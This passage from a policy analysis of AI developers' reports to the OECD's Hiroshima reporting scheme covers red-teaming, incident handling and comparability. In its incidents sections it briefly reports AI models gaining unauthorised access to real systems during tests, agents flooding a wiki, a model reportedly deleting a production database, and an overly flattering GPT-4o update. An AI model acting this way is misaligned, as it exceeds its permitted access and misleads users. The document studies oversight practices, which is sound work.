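1. Microsoft instructs the second model to behave like someone trying to get harmful output from the system.
2. The two hold many simulated conversations, which become the test set.
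3. The judge labels each conversation, following instructions that human experts have written.
4. Microsoft compares a set of the judge's labels with labels from people, and rewrites the instructions where the two disagree.
5. It calculates risk figures from the labelled conversations, such as the share that contain a given kind of harm, and uses them to choose and check safeguards.

The fourth step matters most to anyone who wants to rely on the result. As an invented example, suppose the pipeline runs 1,000 conversations, of which 20 are harmful. The judge catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones. It will flag 18 harmful conversations and about 29 harmless ones, or 47 in all, so the measured rate of harm will be 4.7% when the true rate is 2%.

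The error would also make safeguards look less effective than they are. If engineers added a safeguard that halved the number of harmful conversations to 10, the judge would flag 9 of those and about 30 harmless ones. The measured rate would fall from 4.7% to 3.9%, a drop of less than a fifth. Microsoft checks its judges against people but does not report how often the two agree.

The figures depend just as much on the simulated attacker. A weak one would make almost any product look safe. In 2024, Microsoft further trained parts of the pipeline to write prompts that were better at exposing weaknesses. This is an improvement, but a product's measured risk could now rise from one year to the next only because the test had become harder.

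In the same year, Microsoft extended the pipeline to election information and to protected material such as song lyrics, news, recipes and code. It also added images and audio. It transcribes the audio and runs the text through the existing tests, which would catch a spoken threat but probably not a harm in the sound itself, such as an imitation of a real person's voice.

Microsoft is also the most open of the four companies about the limits of such tests. In its answer on metrics, it describes scientifically valid ways of evaluating generative AI as "nascent" and notes that many widely used benchmarks translate poorly to real settings.

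### Missing results

In their answers to the three questions, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft do not give a success rate for attacks on any model, say how severe the problems were, or give an example of a launch they delayed or cancelled because of a test. These facts would let a buyer judge a specific product rather than only the company's red-teaming programme.

Companies have good reasons to leave out some of these details. A detailed account of a successful attack could help others repeat it, and the OECD told organisations to leave out confidential information. Attack success rates can also mislead. A company that gives skilled testers three months will probably record more successful attacks than one that gives beginners a week, so it would look worse in a comparison. But a company could publish its success rate along with the testers' time and access, and group its findings by severity,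 without revealing how any attack worked.

Fujitsu shows that the figures can exist even where a report omits them. Its report describes a scanner that automatically checks language models for more than 7,700 known vulnerabilities, part of a set of security tools it developed with Ben Gurion University. In Fujitsu's *Researcher Interviews*, the developers explain that the scanner displays an attack success rate and a severity rating on a dashboard after each scan. Fujitsu's answer on testing includes neither figure for any product.

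System cards can supply some of what the reports leave out. OpenAI links to its GPT-4o card for a detailed description of the red-teaming and to its o1 card for the tests by Apollo and METR. A buyer who wanted results would have to find the card for the right model, since the GPT-4o card would help little in judging a later model.

Anthropic covers nearly all of this in other documents. Elsewhere in its report, it confirms that its public documentation includes the results of red-teaming and other tests, and refers readers to the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The report is therefore a poor guide to how much testing Anthropic does. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with solid evaluations of scheming and autonomous research, and OpenAI with strong external testing.

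### From findings to decisions

Question 2b covers how an organisation acts on its test results. Of the four large developers, OpenAI answers it most directly. It says its red-teaming findings "often lead to" changes such as new instructions to the model, retraining or added product safeguards. Model developers, product teams and risk reviewers examine the results and set priorities according to impact, feasibility and the company's risk thresholds.

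Feasibility is a sensible way to choose between two fixes of similar value, but it is less reassuring when the worst problem is also the hardest to fix. OpenAI mentions that evaluations can inform decisions about deployment, but it does not say here whether a severe red-teaming finding with no feasible fix would stop a release.

Google answers 2b by describing its red-teaming again and referring readers back to 1c. There it explains that tests of finished applications inform launch decisions, but doesn't say what result would count against a launch. It also releases products in stages, first to its own staff, then to trusted outside testers and then to a small share of users. Google could stop a release at any of these stages, but it gives no example of having done so. Most of Microsoft's answer describes new features of its measurement pipeline.

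Some of the shorter reports are clearer. ABEJA, a Japanese AI company, states in one sentence that it conducts mandatory tests before release and uses the results to decide whether to deploy. It selects the tests from methods that the industry accepts, but it does not specify which ones or what result a system needs. NTT gives the example that when tests reveal that a system makes things up, the company takes preventive steps that include warning users. A warning is quick and easy to add, but it does not stop the system from making things up. At NEC, the teams that develop and sell a model discuss what to do about risks that an external evaluation has identified.

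### The OECD's finding and the 2026 reports

In its 2025 analysis of the first 20 reports, the OECD found that many organisations "report using" red-teaming and AI-assisted tools. That wording fits the reports. When the OECD (2025) announced the analysis to the press, it went further and said many organisations were developing "increasingly sophisticated" methods. The reports can't establish that trend because there was no earlier round to compare them with.

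The report from Preferred Networks, a Japanese developer of language models, shows why "many" is also difficult to turn into a number. In answer to 1c, the company says it is "considering" red-teaming for its language model products, and in 1f it says an external organisation will do the testing. But in two answers in the report's next section, on intellectual property and on handling vulnerabilities, it says it carries out red-teaming "as necessary".

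These statements may be compatible. Preferred Networks might already red-team its other products, or it might not yet have found it necessary to red-team any. An analyst counting organisations that use red-teaming could therefore include or exclude the company. The public cannot use test results to settle the question, because the company discloses them only when a contract requires it.

Preferred Networks pledged in May 2026 to report under version 2.0, but it was not on the OECD's list of second-cycle reporters at the end of November. The newest information about its testing on the OECD's site was therefore 19 months old, and a reader could not tell whether the company had started red-teaming or was still considering it. The same was true of ABEJA, which had also pledged to report and whose only listed report dated from November 2025.

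The organisations that filed again in October 2026 used a form that combines multiple-choice questions with free text, according to a guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The multiple-choice answers should make it easier to count which organisations do red-teaming, but they are less suited to showing how long the testing lasted, how many people took part and what expertise they had.

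Microsoft's testing has also changed since its first report. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* describes a new AI Red Teaming Agent, which speeds up the search for risks, and tools for evaluating AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. According to SecurityBrief Asia, a trade publication, Microsoft has also set up an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities on six continents and has worked on evaluation with government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Singapore. In 2025 Microsoft described its outside experts without naming any, so the government partners give readers new information about who has examined its systems.

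## What the reports say about incidents

Testing does not catch every dangerous fault. Suppose a nurse notices the hospital chatbot's tenfold dosing error and reports it to the supplier. Someone there has to read the message, judge how serious the fault is, fix it and record what happened. The supplier then has to decide whether to warn other hospitals, a regulator or the public.

Version 1 of the OECD's questionnaire covered all of these steps. Organisations answered questions on how they receive reports (1d and 1e), how they respond (2h), what records they keep (4d), what they share with others (4e) and what they make public (4f). OpenAI, Google and Microsoft describe at least some of these steps. Anthropic again mostly refers readers to its Transparency Hub.

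### Vulnerabilities, abuse and harm caused by a model

The OECD asked about vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse in the same questions, and companies often answered about all of them together. This makes the answers hard to interpret, because companies have to handle each of these problems differently.

A supplier will usually want to keep a vulnerability in a hospital chatbot quiet until it has a fix. If a criminal uses the chatbot to write fraudulent letters to patients, that is abuse, and the supplier can close the account and call the police. If the chatbot gives a wrong dose, there is no attacker or account to close, and other hospitals need to hear about it quickly because their chatbots may be making the same mistake.

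None of the four companies defines an AI incident in its answers. Wei and Heim, who developed a framework for designing incident reporting systems, define incidents as events that "did or could have caused harm" to individuals, property or the environment. A supplier that counted only injuries could receive 50 reports like the nurse's and truthfully record no incidents.

### Intake

All four companies said they use incident reports, including those from other organisations, to help identify risks. They were answering question 1d, the OECD's only yes-or-no question, so their answers don't show how many incident reports they use.

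In a comment box at the end of the section, Google explained its "yes" answer by saying that it collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and written feedback, pays people who report vulnerabilities, and has an information-sharing agreement with other AI developers. A thumbs-down is a weak signal because users press the same button whether the model recommended a dangerous dose or wrote a poem they disliked. Google does not explain how its teams pick out the dangerous cases.

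OpenAI has a form for reporting unexpected or unwanted model behaviour, and a separate bug bounty programme that pays people for finding security flaws. OpenAI does not say how soon anyone reads a submitted form or what kind of message starts an investigation.

Microsoft requires its product teams to build feedback channels into their products and to have a repeatable process for sorting the feedback. Researchers can report concerns through the Microsoft Security Response Center's portal, and employees have several channels, one of them anonymous. Wei and Heim include reporters' anonymity among the seven dimensions of their framework. It probably matters most to employees, who may know about a fault before any customer does and could lose their jobs for reporting it.

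Anthropic's answer to 1e refers to a section of its hub called "Post-Deployment Monitoring". There, *Voluntary Commitments* describes a public disclosure policy with a form for reporting security vulnerabilities. A PDF copy of the text also mentions a private bug bounty programme.

Rewards of this kind are well established. Google has run its programme since November 2010 and recently updated it to encourage reports about AI products. But such programmes attract people who look for weaknesses, and someone who comes across a harmful answer while doing other work may never have heard of them.

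### Response

Microsoft gives the fullest account of what happens after a concern is reported. Expert teams assess the concerns that reach its Security Response Center. If a concern warrants an incident response, specialists bring together the people needed to find the root cause, limit the damage and handle communication. When an outsider reports a vulnerability that meets Microsoft's "triage bar", the company assigns it to the product's developers. The Center then checks the fix, where feasible with the person who reported the vulnerability. Involving that person is useful because they already know how to reproduce the fault.

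Microsoft also has a "bug bar" for sorting concerns about AI. It does not specify in its answers how severe a problem must be to meet either bar, so the hospital cannot tell whether a single wrong dose would qualify.

OpenAI records the risks it identifies in a register, assigns each one an owner and tracks it until someone resolves it. OpenAI lists the teams that may need to take part, from safety research to communications, but doesn't say which one leads.

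OpenAI was more specific when the Future of Life Institute surveyed it for a November 2025 assessment. It described response leads, on-call staff, escalation thresholds and the ability to roll a model back to an earlier version worldwide. As an example, it said it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o after finding that the update made the model overly flattering. Nobody had attacked or misused the model, so this is a rare public case of a company treating a model's ordinary behaviour as a reason for an emergency response.

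Google's answer to question 2h is mostly about prevention. It covers checks after launch, automated red-teaming, the Frontier Safety Framework and a research paper on the safety of more advanced AI. Elsewhere in the report, Google mentions round-the-clock security monitoring and a way to quickly block content flagged as illegal. Wrong medical advice is often legal to publish, so it might not trigger that block.

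None of the four companies gives a time limit for any of these steps.

### Internal records

After each incident, Microsoft reviews what happened and lists the remaining repairs. It gives each repair a short, medium or long timescale depending on severity. A dedicated team tracks the short- and medium-term repairs until they are complete, and the long-term ones become part of the normal engineering work for future releases. Senior executives see the reviews.

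When Microsoft confirms a problem in one AI service, it also opens "companion cases" for other services that use similar models. This is one of the most useful practices in the four reports, because a fault in a model can affect every product built on it. If a hospital's chatbot gets doses wrong because of its model, a pharmacy's chatbot that uses the same model may do so too. Microsoft seems to open these cases only for its own services, though, so a pharmacy that had built its own chatbot on the model would still need a separate warning.

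Microsoft also reports that no "incident-level events" in 2024 resulted from a malfunction of an AI system or arose during benign use, and that every incident involved people trying to get around security measures or misuse its products. None of the other three companies is this specific about its incidents. Microsoft's products may have caused no serious harm in ordinary use that year. Alternatively, under its procedures, which grew out of two decades of software security work, an attack may be more likely to count as an incident than bad advice is. Microsoft gives neither the number of incidents nor a definition of "incident-level", so a reader can't tell which explanation is right.

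According to the same section, Microsoft employees asked the team that reviews sensitive uses of AI for guidance on 396 cases in 2024. These cases were not reports of harm, so the figure is not an incident count. Microsoft says it does not regard a growing number of cases as a success in itself. Incident counts need similar caution, because a company that makes reporting easier will probably record more incidents even if its products are becoming safer.

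OpenAI logs how it sorts and investigates "significant" reported incidents, but doesn't define "significant". It reviews the causes and corrective actions, and shares the lessons with the relevant teams. It also uses the records in internal audits and as evidence for ISO 27001 and SOC 2, two widely used information security schemes. An auditor working to those schemes would want to see how OpenAI handled a data leak, but might have no reason to ask about a model that gave someone the wrong drug dose.

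Google describes its incident management as "mature" in three places but does not describe any record of an incident. It does keep central records of where its models and data came from, which could help engineers trace a fault to its source.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Google and Microsoft cite an agreement with other members of the Frontier Model Forum when they explain how they share information (4e). Anthropic cites the same agreement in its answer to 4f, on incidents. The Forum is a non-profit supported by the AI industry. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), testified to a subcommittee that the Forum's six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

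The members signed the agreement in March 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Their own experts and lawyers had spent the previous year working out its scope, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains. Sharing is voluntary, and it covers the following:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and data poisoning (tampering with what a model learns from);
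- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it;
- capabilities of concern, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute said the details of how the agreement was implemented and used were unclear. The Frontier Model Forum's 2026 *Progress Update* provides some of these details. Members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful ends. It plans to try sharing with non-member developers and to set up more channels with governments as needed.

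The Forum does not say how many exchanges have taken place, how often each company contributes or which safeguards improved as a result. It has good reason to keep the contents of the exchanges confidential, because publishing working jailbreaks would help attackers. Publishing the number of exchanges would carry much less risk. Without that number, the public can't tell whether the companies use the channel often or rarely.

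The agreement also covers less than its place in the reports suggests. The wrong dose would fall outside it unless the cause was something like a jailbreak or tampering. In a May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum itself distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, which it describes as a formal notification. In slides published by the US standards agency NIST, the Forum adds that incident reports normally go one way, from industry to an authority, within a set period after the event. An exchange of jailbreaks among six companies has none of these features, so Anthropic's answer to 4f describes a different activity from the one the OECD asked about.

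Microsoft also tells security companies about vulnerabilities through its Active Protections Program. They learn of flaws before Microsoft's monthly security update so they can prepare protections for their own customers. This is sensible for flaws that a software update can fix. But an update may not fix a model's tendency to give wrong drug doses, and hospitals would need the warning rather than security companies.

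### Disclosure to authorities and the public

OpenAI says it shares information about AI incidents "when appropriate". It may contact business customers, partners or researchers directly, make legally required disclosures, or publish a post about an incident with a broader impact. In each case it weighs transparency against security and confidentiality. These considerations are reasonable, but the hospital could not predict from the answer whether OpenAI would tell it about wrong doses elsewhere.

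OpenAI reports confirmed child sexual abuse material to authorities such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States, the only recipient named in its answers. This commitment is clear about what OpenAI reports, how sure it must be, and who receives the report. OpenAI makes no comparably clear commitment for harm that a model causes. Microsoft says that it tells "appropriate government agencies" about incidents when required, but does not name an agency. Google and Anthropic do not name an authority either, and none of the four companies sets a deadline.

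Microsoft gives the most detailed public account of an incident. An international group collected customers' credentials exposed on public websites and used them to access generative AI services. The group altered what the services could do and resold access, along with instructions for producing harmful content. Microsoft cut off the group's access and took legal action in Virginia, where a court order let it seize a website used in the operation. In February 2025, Microsoft named four of the main developers of the group's tools in an amended complaint.

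Google says it has published information about incidents on its company blog, and links to one example without describing it. It also points to Google Cloud Service Health, a status page. A status page helps when a service goes down, but a hospital's chatbot could recommend the wrong dose without any outage.

The table sorts what the four companies describe by type of problem.

| Problem | How a company mainly finds out | Cases described |
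|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerability | Bug bounties, disclosure forms, its own testing | Crescendo and Skeleton Key, two jailbreak techniques that Microsoft made public |
| Abuse by users | Automated monitoring, investigators, outside reports | Microsoft's court case; covert influence operations in reports that OpenAI links to |
| Harm caused by a model | Feedback buttons and forms | None |

Companies find it easier to talk about abuse, perhaps because someone else is at fault. Some publish figures on it. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025. This disclosure is welcome, but it is not a count of incidents. One person may open several accounts, a banned user may have harmed nobody, and a model giving someone the wrong dose of a drug would not lead to a ban.

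### Existing security procedures

Some companies already have procedures for security incidents that they can extend to AI. KDDI's *Security Portal* describes the Japanese telecommunications company's procedures for information security in general. Employees report incidents, vulnerabilities and suspicious activity through a common system. If information leaks, the relevant departments of a response headquarters meet to deal with it.

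Building on such a system makes sense because employees already know whom to call. It would probably work well if an AI assistant leaked customers' records. But an employee who has learned to watch for leaks and intruders may not think to report that the assistant gave a customer dangerous advice. The severity scales have a similar limit. CVSS, which NEC uses to rate software flaws, has no obvious way to score an assistant's advice to take the wrong dose of a medicine.

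NTT applies a common checklist to classify planned uses of AI as unacceptable, high risk or limited risk. The classification helps it decide how carefully to check a system before launch. NTT would still need a separate scale for incidents, because a tool with a limited-risk use can fail badly.

### The Future of Life Institute's indicator

The Future of Life Institute checked whether eight AI developers had public frameworks for reporting serious incidents. In November 2025 it recorded "No information found" for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. By then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had answered the OECD's questions about incidents.

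OpenAI's investigation logs and Google's crisis response are compatible with the Institute's finding because they are internal procedures, while the Institute was looking for a framework for reporting serious incidents. Such a framework would ordinarily specify what a company must report, to whom and by when. The finding also covers only public information, so a company might have a framework and keep it private.

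The Institute found two promises to notify governments. Anthropic said it would tell a relevant US government body if a model needed stronger protections than its ASL-2 standard, one of the levels in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Google said it aims to share information with authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Both promises depend on what a model can do, so a model well below these levels could give thousands of patients the wrong dose without triggering either promise.

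The most detailed answer on emergency response came from Z.ai, a Chinese developer that has not reported under the G7 scheme. It told the Institute that it can return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this in the past year. It also reported holding a live emergency drill, naming an incident commander and setting up a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies about particular kinds of risk. Like the reports to the OECD, these are a company's own statements, but they are specific enough to check.

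### Incidents and reports in 2026

Several events in 2026 were of the kind the first reports covered least. Between April and July, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests because the test environments were set up incorrectly. The OECD's own incident monitor lists the case as *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Anthropic temporarily halted AI training and strengthened its security protocols. No malicious user was involved, so a system that checked only for abuse by customers could have missed the problem.

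In September, OpenAI confirmed its role in an incident in which AI agents filled a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leadership had known for weeks and said nothing. OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such information. In its 2025 answer, the company had promised to disclose incidents only when appropriate, which would have permitted the delay. The incident also does not clearly fall under the reporting deadlines in the EU's code of practice, which cover security breaches and serious harm.

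Anthropic disclosed a different sort of failure in its August 2026 Risk Report. It had run 133 million chats with contractors while its filters against biological weapons were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that this had raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it also concluded that similar undetected problems were more likely to exist, and it raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". Nobody is known to have been harmed, so whether this was an incident depends on the definition, but an account that left it out would have hidden a serious lapse.

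Outside collections can fill some of the gaps. The AI Incident Database, which gathers reports of harm linked to AI, has an entry on a claim that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted a software engineer's production database. Another entry, with 45 reports, concerns an allegation that OpenAI failed to alert the RCMP, Canada's federal police. The database can include only what somebody has made public. The RCMP allegation still raises the question of when OpenAI would contact the police about a user, which the company's 2025 answers on incidents leave open.

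The OECD had changed its questions by then. In version 2.0, organisations can no longer answer the question about using incident reports with just "yes". They must explain how they use the reports to identify problems, update their risk assessments and trigger corrective action (question 2B). They must also describe what type of information they share (3D) and how they keep and use incident records (23A). A table lets them mark which groups can use their reporting mechanisms, and whether access is permanent or depends on the case. The groups listed include public authorities, business customers and the OECD's own incident monitor.

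These changes should make it harder for organisations to answer a question about incidents by describing a bug bounty. But organisations can choose whether to say when senior leaders or outsiders must be told about an incident, and they do not have to give a definition, a count or a deadline when answering the questions on incidents. The OECD's list shows 35 reports under the new version by the end of November 2026. The October reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft came within weeks of OpenAI confirming the wiki incident.

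## Whether the reports can be compared

Suppose the hospital has reports from two chatbot suppliers and wants to know which one manages risk better. The first-cycle organisations all got the same 39 questions in the same order, but they interpreted them so differently that the hospital would often find a policy described in one report and a product in the other, or an answer in one and only a link in the other. The OECD set up the scheme partly for readers in this position. It promised "comparable information" at the launch, and its website still describes the questionnaire as a "standardised approach".

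### The two main studies

In the OECD's September 2025 analysis of 20 reports, Perset and Fialho Esposito describe the practices they found in each of the questionnaire's seven areas and call the results "preliminary insights". This is a good way to learn what kinds of practice exist, but it gives less idea of how common they are. The summary of the ten main findings uses words such as "many", "most" and "a small number" without giving counts, so "many" of the 20 organisations could mean eight or fifteen.

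The OECD also found that larger technology firms had more advanced ways of evaluating risk. This may well be true, but the reports are weak evidence for it, because larger firms also have more people to write them. A small firm with excellent tests would look less advanced than it is if it gave a two-line answer, and so would Anthropic, whose answers on testing consist of links.

The OECD has an interest in the result because it wrote the questionnaire, runs the scheme and needs organisations to keep volunteering. Its summary calls the scheme a "quiet but significant revolution" and says the reports establish a benchmark for responsible AI, though a disclaimer states that the views are the authors' own. A benchmark is of little use unless readers can measure organisations against it, and the summary acknowledges that comparability is "sometimes limited".

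Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports for their January 2026 study. They also ran a survey that drew 110 responses, and interviewed people who had helped design the scheme, members of civil society, and staff at major developers and deployers. Earlier research had mostly drawn on organisations that reported, so they sought out people who knew little about the scheme and organisations that knew about it but had not taken part.

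They found respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, which gave them a convenience sample of the people who were easiest to reach. The survey can reveal problems that the OECD had missed, but we can't infer much from its percentages about AI developers or deployers in general, especially as researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. Some questions were also slightly leading. According to the study's appendix, people who knew the scheme had to say what its "primary value" was for organisations like theirs, without first being asked whether it had any.

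The study's figures on the reports depend on how the researchers classified each one, not on the survey. The appendix gives only each organisation's country and size and the page count of its report, so a reader who doubted a classification would have to read the report and classify it themselves.

Brookings discloses that Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, give it unrestricted donations, and that one co-author, Joshua Meltzer, had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time the study appeared. It says the donations did not influence the findings. The study is fairly blunt about large developers, which is some reassurance. It found that companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than others, despite having the capacity to answer fully, and referred readers to their own published documents.

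Both studies found that the freedom given to respondents made the reports harder to compare. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, a commentary for the regulatory news service MLex, Hersey (2025) also attributed the reports' "wide variance" partly to the unstructured questionnaire. The OECD's admission carries some weight because it had the most reason to play down the problem.

### Scope and viewpoint

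The reports are hard to compare partly because they describe different things. Bogen and colleagues classified 13 of the 24 reports as company-wide, 10 as a mix of company policy and documentation on specific models, and one as mainly about specific models.

Two of the 24 reports picked at random will usually differ in kind of scope, viewpoint or both. Of the 276 possible pairs, only 123 (45%) have the same kind of scope. Only 43 pairs (16%) match on viewpoint, because just eight organisations wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers.

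Some of the differences between the reports were accidental. Companies told the OECD that they had been unsure whether to describe their organisation or a particular system, and whether to write as a developer or a deployer.

What the hospital can learn from an answer depends on the answer's scope. Microsoft describes its company-wide policy on testing, so the hospital can't tell how Microsoft tested a given chatbot. OpenAI describes how it tested GPT-4o, but that gives little information about the company's next model. Neither approach is more open, and there is no obvious way to decide which answer is better.

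An organisation's line of business also shaped its report. Telecommunications operators and IT services firms tended to describe AI as part of their existing risk management, with ethics committees and legal reviews, and said little about dangers specific to advanced models. Smaller developers often wrote in detail about testing but only briefly about governance. That brevity might point to a real weakness, but a firm with eight employees may have no committees to describe.

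### Links and missing answers

About a third of the 24 reports made extensive use of links, according to Bogen and colleagues. Some organisations used links to add detail to a full answer, and others used them instead of an answer. Replacing answers with links makes comparison much harder, because readers have to search each company's website and the pages may have changed. Larger firms, which had more published material to link to, tended to do this more.

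About a third of the reports also relied on cross-references to the organisation's own earlier answers, which can be hard to follow. For example, Google's answer on outside expertise refers readers to question 1d for its information-sharing agreement with other developers, but its answer to 1d is just "yes". The agreement appears in a comment box at the end of the section, where someone comparing the companies' answers question by question would probably miss it.

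Several organisations marked questions as "not applicable". The rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* required them to answer every question, but the OECD evidently accepted this as an answer. A firm that trains no models could give it because a question about training data doesn't apply to its work. A firm that builds on another company's model could give the same answer because its supplier has the information, even though the firm may face the same risk. A hospital reading the reports would want to know about the second case, but couldn't distinguish it from the first by this answer alone.

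Information missing from a report may exist elsewhere. The OECD found that companies with consumer products tend to publish system cards, while those that sell to other businesses mainly disclose information through contracts. A hospital, for example, might get test results from a supplier during negotiations that aren't in the supplier's report.

### Broad and narrow questions

The OECD often combined several questions in one, so two organisations could answer different parts of it. It also began many questions with "Does your organization", which made it easy to confirm that a practice existed without describing it. For example, Bogen and colleagues found that companies generally said they had privacy policies but wrote little about how they obscure personal details in training data or keep a model from revealing what users have typed.

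Question 2g shows that a narrower question can make answers easier to compare. The fourth of its five parts on security is how often the organisation reviews its security measures. Microsoft reviews its standards at least once a year, and typically reviews the systems it develops during initial design, before release or a major update, and at least annually. OpenAI says its reviews are continuous and that it has an independent audit at least once a year. Google describes "routine" evaluations and audits but gives no interval. Anthropic (2025) answers all five parts with links.

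This is about as close as the four reports come to a fair comparison. The hospital learns that two of the companies commit to a review at least once a year, and because the question was precise, it can also see that Google did not fully answer it. The comparison is still limited, because a thorough review every two years could be worth more than a superficial one every six months.

Even when a question is clear, the answers can cover different stages of work. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they were piloting or planning, so the hospital might compare one supplier's plans with another's current practice.

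### Length

Length is the easiest thing to compare but one of the least useful. Bogen and colleagues list a page count for every report, from 9 for Data Privacy and AI to 60 for Microsoft. Half of the reports have 17 pages or fewer. Among the four large developers, the text ranges from roughly 20,000 characters for Anthropic to 142,000 for Microsoft. These counts include the OECD's questions, which make up a good part of Anthropic's total.

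The second-longest report, at 43 pages, came from TELUS Digital, which marked several sections as not applicable. MGOIT, with fewer than ten employees, wrote 22 pages, more than twice as many as Anthropic. None of the nine Japanese reports is longer than 18 pages, while the median for the seven American ones is 28 pages. This difference may reflect language and reporting habits more than how the companies manage risk.

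Repetition accounts for some of the difference. Microsoft's first answer includes the same paragraph twice, and its answer on how tests lead to action repeats passages from an earlier answer almost word for word. Microsoft also reports that 6,798 people attended seven internal learning sessions on responsible AI in 2024, a precise figure that would not help the hospital much.

A long report can also contain valuable details in unexpected places. For example, Microsoft's answer on governance includes a case study of Smart Impression, a tool that drafts the summary section of radiology reports. Reviewers worried that the tool might write things the radiologist's findings did not support. The product team measured several types of error, such as leaving out a finding or its location in the body. The team kept the feature off by default and required a radiologist to approve each draft before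 it could enter a patient's record.

Microsoft first tried the tool on 40,000 radiology reports from more than 100 radiologists. By the end of a later public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with at most minor edits. These figures don't measure errors, since a tired radiologist might approve a bad draft. This is still probably the most relevant passage for a hospital in any of the four reports, but a reader who compared only the companies' answers on testing would miss it.

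### A scoring example

The hospital might try to get around these problems by scoring the reports. It could choose six items and give each company one of four grades on each. An item is "absent" if the report doesn't cover it, "linked" if the report only refers the reader to another document on the subject, "stated" if the report covers it directly, and "checkable" if the report also gives a name, figure or definition precise enough for an outsider to test.

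| Item | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | Stated | Stated | Stated | Linked |
| Consequence of reaching it | Stated | Stated | Stated | Linked |
| Figures from safety tests | Linked | Linked | Linked | Linked |
| Outside tester | Checkable | Stated | Stated | Linked |
| Definition of an incident | Absent | Absent | Absent | Linked |
| Number of incidents | Absent | Linked | Stated | Linked |

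OpenAI receives the only "checkable" rating because it names its outside testers. For the number of incidents, Google's status page for cloud services counts as a link. Microsoft receives a "stated" rating for the same item because it reports that no incidents in 2024 came from malfunctions or ordinary use, though it gives no total.

The hospital could award one point for "stated", two for "checkable" and none for the other grades. It could also give credit for documents the reports cite, since OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all cite their frontier safety frameworks when they discuss thresholds. The totals depend heavily on how it treats those documents.

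| Scoring rule | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the report's own text counts | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Any linked or cited document earns two points | 8 | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| As above, but links about incidents earn nothing | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

Anthropic comes last with no points under the first rule but first with full marks under the second, even though it wrote almost nothing in the report on any of the six items. The second rule is plainly too generous. The incidents section of Anthropic's website describes a form for reporting security vulnerabilities rather than giving a definition or a count, and Google's status page mainly covers service outages. Once the hospital removes the credit for those links, only one point separates the four companies.

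The third row is still generous, because it counts all the other documents as containing what the hospital wants. Someone who read them all would probably take points off, and would also have to decide whether to use the April 2025 versions or the current ones.

The grades also involve judgement. Microsoft defines each of its tracked capabilities in a sentence, but the definitions depend on undefined terms such as "significant" uplift, so the threshold counts here as "stated" rather than "checkable". A more lenient reader might reasonably call it checkable, which would give Microsoft five points under the first rule and move it from a tie for first place into the lead. If the same reader also accepted the radiology figures as safety test results, Microsoft would have seven points and lead easily.

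The individual rows are more useful than the totals. The hospital could use them to ask a supplier how it defines an incident or who tests its models, without deciding how many marks each answer is worth.

The OECD reports that participants strongly object to ranking because it could penalise honesty and discourage organisations from taking part. Bogen and colleagues note that researchers at the University of Tokyo met similar objections when they proposed a scoring system. The concern is reasonable if readers rank companies by results, since a company could look worse for disclosing more incidents. It is less convincing as an objection to scoring disclosure, because that company would get credit for publishing its number of incidents. Companies whose reports give little detail also have an obvious reason to dislike scores.

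### The case for flexible questions

There are good reasons to be wary of a stricter questionnaire with the same boxes and figures for every developer, even if the hospital's difficulties seem to justify one.

A stricter questionnaire would probably have kept some organisations from reporting. The first cycle's reporters ranged from a preparatory school to several of the world's leading AI developers. The OECD's broad definition of advanced AI also allowed reports from teams that build regional language models or systems that look up answers in a set of documents. A questionnaire that drew useful information from OpenAI would have been mostly irrelevant to the school. Reporting is voluntary, so an organisation that finds the questions unsuitable can decline.

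Uniform questions can also make different systems look the same. A refusal rate, like an attack success rate, depends on how hard the testers tried. If two chatbots each refused 95% of dangerous requests, but only the second faced requests that pharmacists had spent weeks disguising, the second would probably be much safer. A table would show the same rate for both. With two long descriptions, however awkward, a hospital choosing between them could at least see that the tests were different.

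Standard measures pose a serious problem in AI because the science of testing is immature, as Microsoft acknowledges in its report. If the OECD had chosen a few in 2025, companies might have kept working to improve those figures long after researchers had found better measures.

Open questions can also bring out practices that nobody thought to ask about. The OECD did not ask whether companies leave a safety margin between rounds of testing, or whether they check their other products when they find a fault in one. Google covered the first in describing its alert threshold, and Microsoft covered the second in describing its companion cases. The companies would probably not have reported either practice on a tick-box form, and both are among the most useful ideas in the reports for other developers.

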